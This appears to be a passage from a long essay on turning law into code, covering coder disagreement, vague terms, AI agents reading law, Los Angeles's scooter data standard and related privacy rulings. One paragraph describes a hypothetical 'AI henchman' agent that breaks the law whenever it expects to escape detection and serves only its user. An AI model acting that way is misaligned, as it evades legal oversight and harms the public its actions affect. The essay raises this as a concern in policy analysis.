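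Other coding differences could change the law's effect. One coder treated "research or study" as a single condition and another split it into two. Splitting it probably fits the law better, because an Australian court had considered research and study separately. Where the law listed matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider, one of the three coders recorded them as ordinary facts, although "shall" normally creates a duty.

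Three coders are too few to support a general estimate of agreement, and the sections they coded differed between the two weeks, so the meeting may not explain all of the improvement. The result still matters for coding law on a large scale, because a proficient coder reportedly gets through four or five pages of legal text a day. A long statute therefore needs a team whose work fits together, and fewer than four in ten rules matched here even after the meeting and the tidying.

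Researchers have responded by paying more attention to method. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that early projects treated coding as a literal translation of the text, while recent work questions this and tries other ways of interpreting law. In *Explainability by design*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) set out a procedure for turning a fragment of legal text into formal rules and tested it in an experiment. A shared procedure can make coders more consistent with each other, but they cannot use it to determine what a legislature would have said about a case it never considered.

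### Sending the hard cases to a person

The simplest response is to leave the unclear term uninterpreted and have the program refer it to a person, as the British Nationality Act program did with "good character" and the OECD now recommends. In the Copyright Act experiment, the coders put an asterisk in the description of each vague term to show that it needed human interpretation. Witt and colleagues wanted something more robust. An asterisk helps a person reading the code, but software that runs the rule can ignore it. For an AI agent, the program's answer has to include the referral and say what the agent should do while it waits.

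Referring unclear cases to an officer works well for a building permit, where the applicant can wait a week. It is much harder for a fleet of robots. If 300 robots each meet 20 unclear situations a day and an officer needs two minutes per situation, the reviews take 200 hours a day, which is full-time work for 25 officers. The town could tell its robots to stop whenever the answer is unclear, but that would turn the vague rule into a strict ban, and the stopped robots would block the pavement.

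People who review a computer's decisions also tend to trust them too much. Hartzog and colleagues describe this tendency, called automation bias, and note that people rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a fault. They still propose that whenever a government automates one stage of enforcement, it should deliberately keep human judgement at a later one. If cameras detect the offences, a person should review what they flag. If software also decides who is guilty, a person should review that decision, and if it issues the penalty too, a person should hear the appeal. This is less work for staff than judging every unclear case in advance, but some mistakes will reach the public before a person reviews them.

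Referral also depends on the coder noticing that a term is unclear. "Good character" is obviously vague, but a coder could easily miss the ambiguity in "research or study" or in a speed limit.

### Publishing more than one reading

A regulator could also publish several acceptable interpretations and let software test an action against all of them. In the robot example, it would publish both the 1-metre and the 1.5-metre versions. In the rain, both versions would allow speeds below 3.6 km/h and prohibit speeds above 4.7 km/h, so only the speeds in between would be in doubt. Publishing a single official number would hide that uncertainty from the operator.

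De Koker and others have argued, as did a 2020 article in The Conversation, that citizens are entitled to act on any reading of the law that a court would accept, even if the government prefers another. A single official program makes it harder for them to act on a reading that differs from the coded one.

Coding each acceptable reading of an ambiguous law works only when there are few readings. Ten unclear terms with two readings each produce 1,024 versions of the rule. Operators would also tend to adopt whichever reading was cheapest for them, so the most lenient one would in effect become the rule. Someone would still have to choose which readings are acceptable.

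### A command for every situation

The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett expect technology to make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), they describe "microdirectives", specific commands that a machine works out for one person in one situation. The legislature sets a goal, such as safe roads. Software predicts which behaviour best serves that goal in each set of circumstances and sends the person a simple instruction. A driver would not have to work out what "reasonable speed" means, because the dashboard would show a limit for that road and weather at that moment.

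A microdirective is a separate order for each case. This addresses Plato's complaint, quoted by Hartzog and colleagues, that no law can prescribe precisely what is best for everyone, because people and their circumstances differ too much. A town could use a compliance interface to deliver these orders, for example by sending every robot a new speed limit whenever it starts to rain.

But the software needs a much more exact goal than "safe roads". The safest speed is zero, so someone has to state how many minutes of delay are worth one fewer injury. This is the same choice as between 1 metre and 1.5 metres, but it is now inside a predictive model, where a councillor is less likely to find it. Hart's second reason for open texture also applies, because legislatures often haven't decided what they want in enough detail to give a machine a target.

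The commands also depend on the data. Hartzog and colleagues imagine a robotic car that drives at 15 mph on a motorway because a repair crew forgot to remove an electronic sign. A human driver would see that the roadworks had gone. A microdirective might also set a speed limit that lasts only a few seconds and applies to one driver. To contest an accusation of breaking it, that driver would need a record of the data the system had and how it calculated the limit.

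### Letting the AI read the law

*Law-Following AI* proposes leaving the law uncoded and relying on current models' ability to read ordinary legal language. An agent could find the relevant law, reason about it, keep track of changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Agents would not have to obey every law perfectly and, like a careful business, could sometimes take an action that might turn out to be illegal. The case is strongest for basic criminal and constitutional law, and for agents that exercise government power.

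The proposal also separates understanding the law from wanting to follow it. An "AI henchman" understands the law well but cares only about its user's interests. It obeys when disobedience would harm its user and breaks the law when it expects to get away with it. Better legal reasoning would make such an agent more dangerous, and tests of legal ability don't measure whether an agent wants to follow the law.

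Models do well when the law gives a clear answer. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran asked OpenAI's GPT-5 which state's law should govern a car accident, a problem other researchers had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they report that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so about half the time.

Harder questions produce less consistent answers. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme gave models the facts and both sides' arguments from real court cases and asked which side should win. They asked each of the 500 questions several times, with the models' randomness set as low as possible. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 all sometimes gave different answers to the same question. These were difficult cases on which judges might also disagree, and newer models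 have since replaced all three. Still, an answer that can change when the software asks again is of little help to an operator who needs to know whether a robot's route is lawful before it sets out.

In another experiment relevant to Fuller's truck, *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal and varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. The reverse was true of 31 federal judges who had taken the same test. The model's approach is mostly an advantage for a regulator who wants every operator to get the same treatment, but it is less desirable when the right answer is to make an exception that no earlier case mentions.

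None of these experiments tested whether an agent could notice a legal question by itself in the middle of a task, as *Law-Following AI* requires. The researchers supplied the question, the facts and often the arguments. The evidence supports letting agents read plain-text rules whose meaning is fairly settled. For vague rules, two companies' models may still give different answers, and the regulator would need a record of how each agent interpreted the rule to resolve the difference.

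### Who has the last word

Every response to ambiguity that ends with an official program faces the rule-of-law objection that once the state publishes its own coded reading, people will follow the code, officials will apply it, and courts will have less and less say in what the law means. The Conversation's article asks whether official code for complex laws could be unconstitutional, because it might limit the courts' role in interpreting them.

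Diver bases the objection on how legal rules and code take effect. A legal rule has no effect until someone interprets it in a particular situation, and the people affected can argue about that interpretation. Self-executing code takes effect without anyone interpreting it first. Diver calls a system that preserves room for argument "legality" and one that simply expects people to comply "legalism". On this view, the flexibility of ordinary language helps law protect people, so removing it would be a loss even if the code were accurate.

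One good reply is that most rules-as-code projects don't try to replace legal judgement. Diver places them on a range from labels that make statutes easier to search to laws that a legislature issues as code and enforces automatically. Very few are near the automatic end. Another good reply is that the text of the law remains binding and anyone can appeal, so a court can always correct the program.

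The right to appeal protects people less than it appears to, partly because of timing. Australian courts, for example, can decide only real disputes about someone's rights or duties. They can't review a program before its release to determine whether it implements the statute correctly, so someone has to suffer from the error and then be willing to sue.

Australia's "robodebt" scheme shows how much harm can occur in the meantime. The system compared welfare records with tax data and automatically raised debts against people it judged overpaid. It often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, although benefits depended on income in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while out of work. The government raised hundreds of thousands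 of wrong debts this way and later settled a class action worth more than A$1.8 billion.

Some people appealed against robodebt and won, but each successful appeal cancelled only that person's debt and did not change the program. Tribunal members began rejecting the averaging method in 2017. The government did not challenge those rulings, and it kept using the method until late 2019, around the time of a Federal Court case. Supporters of rules as code can fairly respond that robodebt's calculations were not an official published version of the law, and that lawyers might have found the mistake sooner if they could have inspected the code.

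The objection is stronger for a compliance interface than for a benefits calculator. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a calculator can still apply. A robot delivering lunches will leave the square at 12:40 if it receives a binding order to do so, and a successful appeal three months later comes too late for the lunches to be delivered. If regulators send orders based on coded law, the right to appeal needs to come with a duty to act on the result. When a court or tribunal rejects the coded reading, the regulator should correct the program and review the program's earlier decisions.

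## How Los Angeles read and instructed scooter fleets

Shared scooters were a good place to try out a compliance interface because most scooter rules concern numbers, places and times, and so avoid many of these difficulties. Los Angeles created the best-known such interface, the Mobility Data Specification (MDS), in 2018.

### Why the city wrote a standard

Lime put dockless bikes in two Los Angeles neighbourhoods in November 2017, and within a year Lime and its rival Bird had released electric scooters without the city's approval. The city council temporarily banned dockless vehicles in March 2018 while officials wrote regulations. In *Dockless Bike/Scooter Share Pilot Program Update*, LADOT's general manager, Seleta Reynolds (2020), writes that the companies had an incentive to launch suddenly, which showed investors that a city was open for business, and to crowd the pavement with scooters,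 so that riders could always find one.

Cities that tried to regulate these fleets each asked for different data in a different format, so operators built custom feeds at great cost and had to negotiate with each city over every item it wanted. A shared format would settle those arguments once. Reynolds also wanted to change who held the information. In a talk at Harvard in spring 2018, Reynolds said that many of the new transport firms were really "data companies", according to CityLab's *Sick of tech disrupters, LA becomes one*.

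LADOT's *Mobility Data Specification Information Briefing* (2018) described a system in which operators would report how many vehicles were in use, where they were and what condition they were in. In the "very near future", the city's software might also stop a rider from ending a trip until the scooter was in a proper parking area. The briefing suggested that the system might later be used for driverless cars and drones.

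In March 2019, LADOT issued one-year permits to eight operators for 36,170 vehicles in total, on condition that they supplied data through MDS. Riders took 10.3 million trips in the first year.

### The parts of the specification

MDS now has six APIs. The Open Mobility Foundation, a city-led organisation that maintains the standard, lists them in its *Mobility Data Specification*.

| API | Who runs it | Who uses it | What it carries | First released |
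|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Operator | City | Past and recent trips and vehicle activity | June 2018 |
| Agency | City | Operator | Reports of events as they happen | April 2019 |
| Policy | City | Operator | Rules | October 2019 |
| Geography | City | Operator | Boundaries of the areas that rules refer to | October 2019 |
| Jurisdiction | City | Other authorities and operators | Boundaries between authorities | March 2021 |
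| Metrics | City or its contractor | Users of the city's data | Standard statistics | March 2021 |

A city's software can use the Provider API to request data from an operator, such as all the trips in a particular past hour. If nobody rode, the operator's system returns an empty list. If the data are not ready, it returns a code meaning "processing", so the city doesn't mistake a delay for an hour without trips.

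With the Agency API, the operator's software instead contacts the city whenever something happens to a vehicle, so the city has current information without requesting it.

A city that wants something changed publishes a new rule, because MDS has no separate API for giving orders. The city can address the rule to a single operator, and the operator's software has to fetch it. The operator then decides how to make its vehicles comply, perhaps by slowing the motor or showing the rider a message.

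### One trip, message by message

LADOT requires a company to register each new scooter before putting it on the street in Los Angeles. The company's software sends the city a permanent identifier for the scooter and a description of the vehicle. The draft Agency API (LADOT, 2019) specifies that the request also includes an access token, which identifies the company.

At 6:10 a.m., a worker leaves the scooter in a marked bay. The operator reports a `provider_drop_off` event with the scooter's identifier, location and the time. The city's system then lists the scooter as available.

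At 8:00 a.m., a rider unlocks a scooter with the company's app. The operator reports a `trip_start` event with the scooter's identifier, the location, the time and a trip number. Los Angeles required the starting location within five seconds, according to CityLab. The rider's name, phone number and card details stay with the company, but someone could still identify the rider by matching the trip with other information.

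From 8:00 to 8:12, the scooter records a series of positions, and the operator has 24 hours to send Los Angeles the route. In its *Shared Urban Mobility Device RFP Data Reqs and Specs* (2021), the Metropolitan Government of Nashville & Davidson County instead asked for real-time data, with a position at least every 30 seconds and coordinates to five decimal places, or about a metre.

At 8:12 a.m., the rider parks and ends the trip. Within five seconds, the operator sends a `trip_end` event with the new location, and the scooter becomes available again. When a worker later takes it off the street, the operator sends `service_end`, the last message in the sequence that LADOT (2019) taught developers in a webinar.

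If the `trip_end` message never arrives, the city's system may show a parked scooter as still moving and leave it out of a count of parked vehicles. LADOT's later standard for taxis (2022) therefore requires every trip number to have one start followed by one end. LADOT warns that broken records could lead the city to undercount trips and lose revenue.

Uber, which owned the Jump fleet, refused to send some of the required data and ended up in court with the city.

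### A cap written as data

One of the Venice rules let each operator deploy up to five vehicles in each marked parking bay, or "drop zone". A simplified version in the style of the Policy API might look like this:

```
name:         Venice drop zone 7
start_date:   1 June 2019
rule_type:    count
geographies:  drop zone 7
statuses:     available, after provider_drop_off
maximum:      5
start_time:   05:00
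end_time:     10:00
```

To find a breach, software takes the latest event for each of the operator's scooters. It counts the scooters inside drop zone 7 whose status matches the rule and compares the total with five.

Suppose one company has eight scooters in the bay at 9 a.m. Its workers dropped off six, and riders left the other two. The software leaves out those two because their last event is `trip_end`, so the company is one over the limit. If the city's coder had listed every available scooter, including those left by riders, the company would be three over. The word "deploy" in the written rule supports counting only the scooters that workers dropped off, but someone still has to notice the difference between the two counts.

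The operator can run the same check before its worker unloads a sixth scooter. It can't check the other Venice cap, which allowed 150 vehicles across 22 drop zones. At five vehicles per zone, one operator could place only 110, so the limit of 150 makes sense only as a total for all companies. As in the market square, only the city can calculate that total.

Banning scooter deployment elsewhere in Venice requires a second rule that sets a maximum of zero for the whole neighbourhood. MDS software applies the rules in order and ignores any vehicle that has already matched one, so a scooter in a permitted bay does not trigger the wider ban.

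MDS also keeps old versions of rules and boundaries. The Open Mobility Foundation says a city should not change a boundary after publishing it. To enlarge a drop zone, the city publishes a new boundary and a new rule that names the rule it replaces. Anyone checking a past breach can then use the map that applied at the time.

Few councillors or scooter riders can read these files. *The Policy API*, documentation from Vianova, which sells mobility software to cities, describes a tool that turns each published rule into an English sentence with its dates and vehicle type. A lawyer could compare that sentence with the by-law, but it will repeat any mistake in the code.

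### The Venice zone

LADOT set up the Venice Special Operations Zone in May 2019 because the area had some of the city's highest concentrations of scooters and people were riding illegally on the boardwalk, the beach bike path and along the canals. Besides the two caps, the rules allowed operators to put vehicles out only between 5 and 10 a.m. After that, they could move vehicles only into the drop zones. Where riding was illegal, operators had to cut the motor so that the scooter's top speed was zero.

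*Digital Policy Means Digital Tools*, a 2022 brochure from the software vendor Lacuna, gives the same figures as the city's report. It also lists a two-hour maximum response time among the Venice rules, but the city's report shows that this limit was a permit condition for all of Los Angeles. The limit applied to complaints residents made between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. through MyLA311, the city's system for non-emergency requests.

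The accounts differ more on how the rules reached the companies. The brochure says that operators had convenient access to current policies and that LADOT could communicate with them "easily and consistently". But the Policy API came out only in October 2019, five months after the zone opened. According to Reynolds, LADOT drew boundaries with mapping software, coded the rules in its own policy tool and told operators about them by email. Reynolds calls the wording of those first-year emails "ambiguous and informal".

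The problem with emailing rules to operators was clearest at CicLAvia, a series of events that close streets to cars for a day. For an event in August 2019, LADOT drew a geofence around about fourteen blocks of Hollywood. Four operators had more than 200 scooters nearby. The city's policies for these events covered speed limits, starting and ending trips, and deploying vehicles. The city had coded its rules, but people at each company still had to interpret an email, and some operators read it less strictly than others and only slowed their scooters down. LADOT planned to publish its rules through MDS in the second year.

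Operators could turn even a clear rule into either a control on the scooter or a suggestion to the rider. An operator could use a geofence to cut a scooter's motor at the boardwalk. For the drop zones, several companies only marked the locations on the maps in their apps. Lime labeled one a "preferred parking zone" in its app and asked the rider to park there.

LADOT enforced the Venice rules mostly on foot. Staff and consultants went out every month to count scooters and check where they were parked. An operator that exceeded five vehicles in a bay, or deployed outside the bays, first got a warning and could then lose access to the zone. In several cases LADOT suspended a company from Venice for seven days.

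Reynolds reports that all operators together deployed an average of 270 vehicles a day before the zone and 15 afterwards. Complaints fell by nearly 30% between June and September, while overall ridership rose. These results are encouraging, but the comparison is weak because the city had no similar neighbourhood without a zone to compare with Venice, and it evaluated its own programme with the help of paid consultants. The report doesn't explain why the companies ended up with only a tenth of the 150 vehicles they were allowed. It illustrates the change with two maps, one from Sunday, 5 May and the other labelled "Sunday, September 16, 2019". That date was a Monday, when a beach neighbourhood is likely to be quieter.

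A fall from 270 to 15 is still too large for the day of the week to explain, so the zone probably did reduce the number of scooters operators left there. It is less clear how much of the fall was due to MDS, because LADOT also marked out bays, installed a parking corral, sent inspectors and suspended companies from a profitable area.

For the second year, LADOT proposed a more systematic set of penalties. An operator would get 10 points for exceeding a zone's cap and 25 for failing to enforce a no-riding geofence. It would get none if it fixed a safety violation within one hour or any other violation within two. At 50 points in a year, it would face a $25,000 fine and lose the use of a tenth of its fleet for a week. Because operators would have so little time to fix a violation, they would benefit from fast data as much as the city would.

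Results were later less impressive Downtown, which also became a Special Operations Zone. The neighbourhood council, DLANC (2024), wrote that the zone had "partially helped" but that scooters still blocked pavements across the area. A motion before the Los Angeles City Council (2024) listed this among residents' main complaints. In March 2026, the city was still working on scooter parking and access to pavements (Los Angeles City Council, 2026). Riders decide where most of the scooters end up by the afternoon, which a cap on companies' morning deployment does not control.

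### Errors in the data

LADOT's inspectors used a phone app to check each scooter's actual location against the one reported through MDS. In November 2019 they found that the data were correct for most vehicles, but one operator had reported the wrong status for more than 30% of its fleet. Other checks found unregistered scooters, and scooters still on the street that operators had reported as removed. After LADOT raised these problems, the companies corrected the records of thousands of vehicles.

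Reynolds argues that MDS makes it harder for operators to manipulate data. It probably does make inconsistencies easier to find, such as a trip that has an end but no start. But false reports can also be consistent, and the city found the worst errors by sending people to check in person.

Satellite positioning was also too imprecise for some of LADOT's purposes. One of its inspection forms required a position accurate to within 30 feet, but a screenshot in the report shows a phone with an accuracy of only 32.8 feet, or 10 metres. An error of that size can place a scooter on the wrong side of a street. In Hollywood, LADOT wanted a geofence that covered only the pavements of the Walk of Fame, but the available technology wasn't precise enough. The same error can affect the drop-zone calculation. If one of the six scooters appears ten metres from where it stands, the software may count five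 and find no breach.

Parking rules need even greater precision. Riders had to leave scooters in the strip of pavement set aside for benches and bike racks, which could be as little as three feet wide, and keep six feet clear for pedestrians. LADOT had to check this by eye. Its inspectors found that one in five vehicles left too little room to pass, 7% blocked an access ramp and 8% had tipped over. The city considered requiring sensors that detect fallen scooters, but held back because the sensors were inconsistent and operators might manipulate the readings.

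Residents made 12,653 requests about scooters and dockless bikes in roughly a year, and operators resolved 68% of them within the required two hours. Some delays had physical causes. For example, only companies with dive teams could quickly retrieve scooters from the bottom of the Venice canals. Other delays occurred because a few operators' software collected new complaints from the city only every two hours or less often, so the deadline could pass before anyone at the company saw the request.

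### Faster revisions and decisions at the edge

Rudmark, Sandberg and Watson (2023), in *Lessons from the Regulation of E-scooters through the MDS Standard*, studied how cities use MDS and drew three conclusions. First, real-time data change how fast cities revise their policies. Second, access to data lets some small decisions move to "the edge", closer to the vehicle and away from a central office. Third, cities will write some policies as fixed and others as flexible, with different procedures for amending them. Because the paper is a case study, it is better evidence of how policymaking changed than of whether scooters blocked pavements less.

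Los Angeles revised its fees for scooter operators after trip data showed that its initial incentives weren't working. In the first year, the city charged operators less for vehicles in disadvantaged communities and let each company deploy up to 5,000 extra vehicles in such parts of the San Fernando Valley. But all the operators together never averaged more than 551 vehicles a month in those areas. The city then replaced the charge per vehicle with a charge per trip that varied by area.

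The city received scooter data within seconds, but changing the fees took much longer. Operators received their pilot permits in March 2019, and the council did not approve the permanent programme with the new fees until March 2021. The permit programme is part of the city's municipal code, while the department's general manager approves the detailed rules (LADOT, 2025). This division fits the study's third conclusion: the department can alter a drop zone by itself, but it needed a council vote to change the basis of the fees.

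A scooter that slows down at a boundary is a simple case of a decision at the edge, since no official has to spot the rider and the city doesn't have to send a message at that moment. Someone has to load the boundary beforehand, though, and the deadlines for doing so suit planned events such as street festivals better than sudden fires. Nashville gave operators 48 hours to put a changed no-ride or slow-ride area into effect. Los Angeles could create emergency geofences for fires and other dangers, typically with less than 72 hours' notice. Its draft rules for the second year also required operators to deactivate and remove every vehicle from an area when the department notified them of an emergency.

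### Other cities and other vehicles

LADOT handed MDS to the Open Mobility Foundation in November 2019. By July 2020 more than 90 cities used it, and the foundation now counts over 200 cities and public agencies in 21 countries and more than four dozen operators. Developers were still updating it in March 2026, according to the code records for the Open Mobility Foundation's *mobility-data-specification* (2018).

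Version 2.0 extended MDS beyond scooters. It has separate "modes" for shared cars, delivery robots, passenger services such as taxis, and small vehicles such as scooters and bikes. It also includes a machine-readable description of every message, which companies can use to test their data before sending it to a city.

Some of this wider use has already begun. Los Angeles requires taxi companies to report events within five seconds, much as it did for scooters. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, asks commuter shuttle operators for a selection of MDS data, as its *Mobility Data Specification (MDS) and General Transit Feed Specification (GTFS)* sets out. Bergen has gone further than most European cities. The City of Stockholm's *Data driven regulation of Micromobility* (2022) describes a one-year trial in which scooter companies shared data through Vianova's platform. The National Academies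 found that standards and data sharing were much less consistent for shared transport other than scooters and bikes.

The foundation's figure of 200 cities and agencies includes authorities that use MDS whether or not they send rules to the fleets. MDS is modular, so each authority chooses the parts it wants. One may only collect trip data to plan bike lanes, while another also publishes speed limits and no-parking areas for operators' software to fetch.

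## The court fights over Los Angeles's vehicle data

Los Angeles made sharing trip data a condition of its scooter permits, so an operator could not withhold the parts it objected to and keep operating. Uber tried to do that with its Jump fleet. The dispute raised the question of when the Constitution lets a regulator demand a continuous record of what a company's customers do. Any compliance interface in the United States will raise the same question.

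### Uber and the live feed

Uber refused to supply Jump's data in real time and offered to send it after a delay or as combined figures. It argued that live records of individual trips would compromise its riders' privacy, because anyone who knew where and when a trip began could often work out who took it.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *Justin Sanchez, et al. v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation, et al* (2021), the city council listed its reasons for wanting data in the 2018 ordinance that created the permits. The council wanted to decide how many scooters each area needed, stop them piling up on pavements, and adjust its rules "in real time". Uber's offer would have been enough for the first purpose, but an inspector could not have used it to learn at 9 a.m. that a company had six scooters in a bay meant for five. In that first year,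 though, LADOT was still emailing its rules to operators and checking Venice on foot, so it had little immediate use for a report that arrived within five seconds. It needed live data mostly for the system it planned to build.

Uber also had commercial reasons to resist. Trip records show where demand is, information that competitors would want, and LADOT had already suggested extending the system to other kinds of vehicle. A privacy argument can be sound even if a company makes it for commercial reasons, but Uber's interests were not the same as its riders'.

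In late October 2019 Uber threatened to sue over the data rule, and at the start of November LADOT suspended Jump's permit. Uber appealed to the city and lost the administrative hearing. In March 2020 Jump sued in federal court. According to the legal scholar Botero Arcila, its two main arguments were that the data rule worked as a warrantless search and that the data belonged to Jump as part of its business records. Botero Arcila warns that if courts accepted both arguments for all platform data, already powerful companies would become even harder to regulate.

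No court decided whether Jump was right. Uber handed the business to its rival Lime in May 2020 and dropped the case. By then, scooter riders were about to bring a different challenge to the city's data rule.

### The riders' lawsuit

Justin Sanchez and Eric Alejo, who rented scooters to get to work and visit friends, sued the city in June 2020. They claimed that MDS violated California's constitution, a state privacy statute, and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". Under the amendment, a court first asks whether the government carried out a search, and only then whether the search was unreasonable.

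Judge Dolly Gee dismissed the case in February 2021, and a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the dismissal in 2022. FindLaw reproduces the appeals court's amended opinion, *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation*. Because the case ended before either side had to produce evidence, both courts had to accept the complaint's plausible factual claims. According to the Ninth Circuit, the complaint alleged that MDS located scooters to within 1.11 centimetres. That is about the distance represented by the seventh decimal place of a coordinate, so the figure probably describes the data format and not the accuracy of a scooter's GPS. According to Judge Gee's order, the complaint gave the accuracy as "a few dozen feet".

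The city first argued that Sanchez lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because he feared only that someone might later analyse the data and identify him. The Ninth Circuit held that he could sue because he alleged that the collection itself already violated his rights, whether or not that claim was correct.

He lost on the next question because of the third-party doctrine, the rule that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court established it in two cases from the 1970s. In *United States v. Miller*, investigators obtained a customer's cheques and deposit slips from his banks, and in *Smith v. Maryland*, police recorded the numbers a telephone subscriber dialled. The Court held that neither was a search, because both men had given the information to a business and taken the risk that the business would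 pass it on.

Sanchez relied on an exception the Supreme Court made in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained wireless carriers' records of which masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search even though the carriers owned the records. It reasoned that the records revealed far more about a person than a list of dialled numbers, and that people don't really choose to share them, because a phone creates them just by being on and modern life is hard to manage without one.

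The Ninth Circuit found that neither reason applied to scooters. A rider chooses to rent one and knows that the company must track it to calculate the fare. Sanchez had also attached Lyft's privacy policy to his complaint, in which the company told customers that it would share location data with governments to comply with local law. This last point is weaker than it looks, because a promise to obey the law covers whatever the law requires and so can't help a court decide what the law may require.

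The court also thought the records revealed much less than a phone's location records. They tracked scooters, which belonged to the operator and changed riders after each trip. If someone rode one scooter to work on Friday, another on Saturday and a third on Sunday, nothing in the data would connect the three trips. The judges compared this with *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which the Supreme Court held that police did not conduct a search when they used a radio beeper to follow a car on one journey on public roads. Sanchez alleged that the city could easily identify riders by matching MDS data with other information, but he did not allege that it had done so.

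Finally, the court said that scooters, unlike phones, are not indispensable. The privacy group EPIC and the Center for Democracy and Technology had argued to the judges that a scooter may be the only practical choice for people on low incomes whose neighbourhoods have no public transport (EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Okays Los Angeles Program Tracking E-Scooter Riders' Location*).

The state claim failed for a procedural reason. California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts how public bodies can compel companies to hand over data from electronic devices, but it limits who can sue. The state's attorney general can bring a case, and a person whose information is the target of a warrant or order can ask "the issuing court" to cancel it. Sanchez could not make that request because no court had issued an order for the scooter data. The judges therefore did not decide whether MDS complied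 with the Act.

The Ninth Circuit called its decision narrow and gave no view on what would happen if the city shared the data with police or used it to identify riders. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the ruling doesn't necessarily cover a police request made directly to a scooter company.

### Searching without a warrant

Judge Gee's second reason for dismissing the case was that collecting the data, even if it was a search, was a reasonable administrative search. Such a search serves a regulatory purpose, such as safety, rather than a criminal investigation, and often requires no warrant or suspicion of a particular person. A court instead weighs the strength of the privacy interest, the extent of the government's intrusion, the importance of the government's purpose, and how well the search serves that purpose.

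The riders agreed that any search here would be administrative, so the dispute was over how to weigh their privacy against the city's need for the data. Judge Gee thought the city could learn, at most, where someone had gone on rented scooters, and that even this would take a great deal of work to piece together. Against that, the city faced an entirely new industry whose vehicles were blocking pavements. The riders said the city had never explained why it needed such precise routes. Judge Gee thought it "self-evident" that knowing which streets people used and where they stopped would help the city to write its rules. That information does help with planning bike lanes, but this doesn't explain why the city needed a separate record of every trip.

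The riders also cited *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles had required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because it didn't allow precompliance review, a chance for a hotel to object before a neutral decision-maker before handing over its register. Judge Gee replied that *Patel* concerned an officer who could pick out a particular hotel, whereas MDS collected the same data about every ride, so no official could single anyone out.

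Because the Ninth Circuit found no search, it did not need to consider any of this, and it expressly left the question open in a footnote that appears in FindLaw's text of the opinion. The question became more important in 2026, when the Supreme Court changed the law on what counts as a search of location data.

### Two hours of phone location

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, but on video the robber seemed to be talking on a phone. They got a warrant ordering Google to search its Location History, a service that recorded the position of a user's phone about every two minutes.

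Google first gave police location data, without names, for all 19 users it had recorded within 150 metres of the credit union during an hour around the robbery. The officers chose nine of those users, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including any beyond the 150-metre radius. Finally, the officers asked for three names, including that of Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors then charged.

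In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court majority that police had conducted a search when they obtained this data. The government had argued that two hours was too short to reveal much. Kagan answered that even one trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be private, and that the Fourth Amendment has no grace period. Officers could also pick any two hours from a record of everything, so the short period was more a convenience for them than a limit on their power.

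The government also argued that users had shared their movements voluntarily because they had to turn Location History on. Kagan noted that Google repeatedly prompted people to do so without telling them how often or how precisely it would record their location. Almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email or saving a photo, requires opting in to some company's service. Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

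The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court. Chatrie may still lose, because courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant.

Accounts of the vote differ because the justices split differently on the result, the reasoning, and whether there had been a search. Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) correctly gives the result as 6–3, but only five justices, including Kagan, supported the majority's reasoning. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but because the location history was Chatrie's own property. Among the three dissenters, Justices Samuel Alito and Amy Coney Barrett thought there had been no search. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of Alito's dissent that said the Court should not have decided the case.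 The count was therefore six to two that there had been a search, which is the question that matters for scooters.

### Does the scooter ruling survive?

None of the justices mentioned *Sanchez* in *Chatrie*, which leaves later courts to decide whether the scooter ruling still holds. Commentators disagree about how far *Chatrie* reaches. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it mainly a modest extension of *Carpenter*, while Alito predicted "seismic waves". The law firm Fenwick expects it to protect other records as sensitive as location. *Navigating Chatrie* (2026), written for the car industry by the law firm Venable, suggests that contracts should settle who answers police requests for vehicle data and how long companies keep the data.

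A rider who sued today could challenge *Sanchez* on several grounds. The Ninth Circuit relied on MDS recording only single trips, but the Supreme Court has now rejected the idea that a short record is automatically unprotected. The Ninth Circuit also contrasted scooter data with the 127 days of phone records in *Carpenter*. Kagan has since made clear that the line in *Carpenter* was seven days, and *Chatrie* removed that line. Because people rent scooters through a phone app, a rider could also argue that unlocking one is among the ordinary things phone users do.

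The city would answer that MDS tracks scooters, and the Court's holding covers only phone location. Location History kept running when the phone was idle, and even after the user had deleted the app that first turned it on. It could show which floor of a building someone was on. A scooter stays in the street when its rider goes inside, and the rider knows the company is tracking it. Kagan also distinguished *Knotts* partly because that case involved only public roads, which leaves the Ninth Circuit's comparison with a single car journey largely intact. I expect this to be the city's best argument that there was no search.

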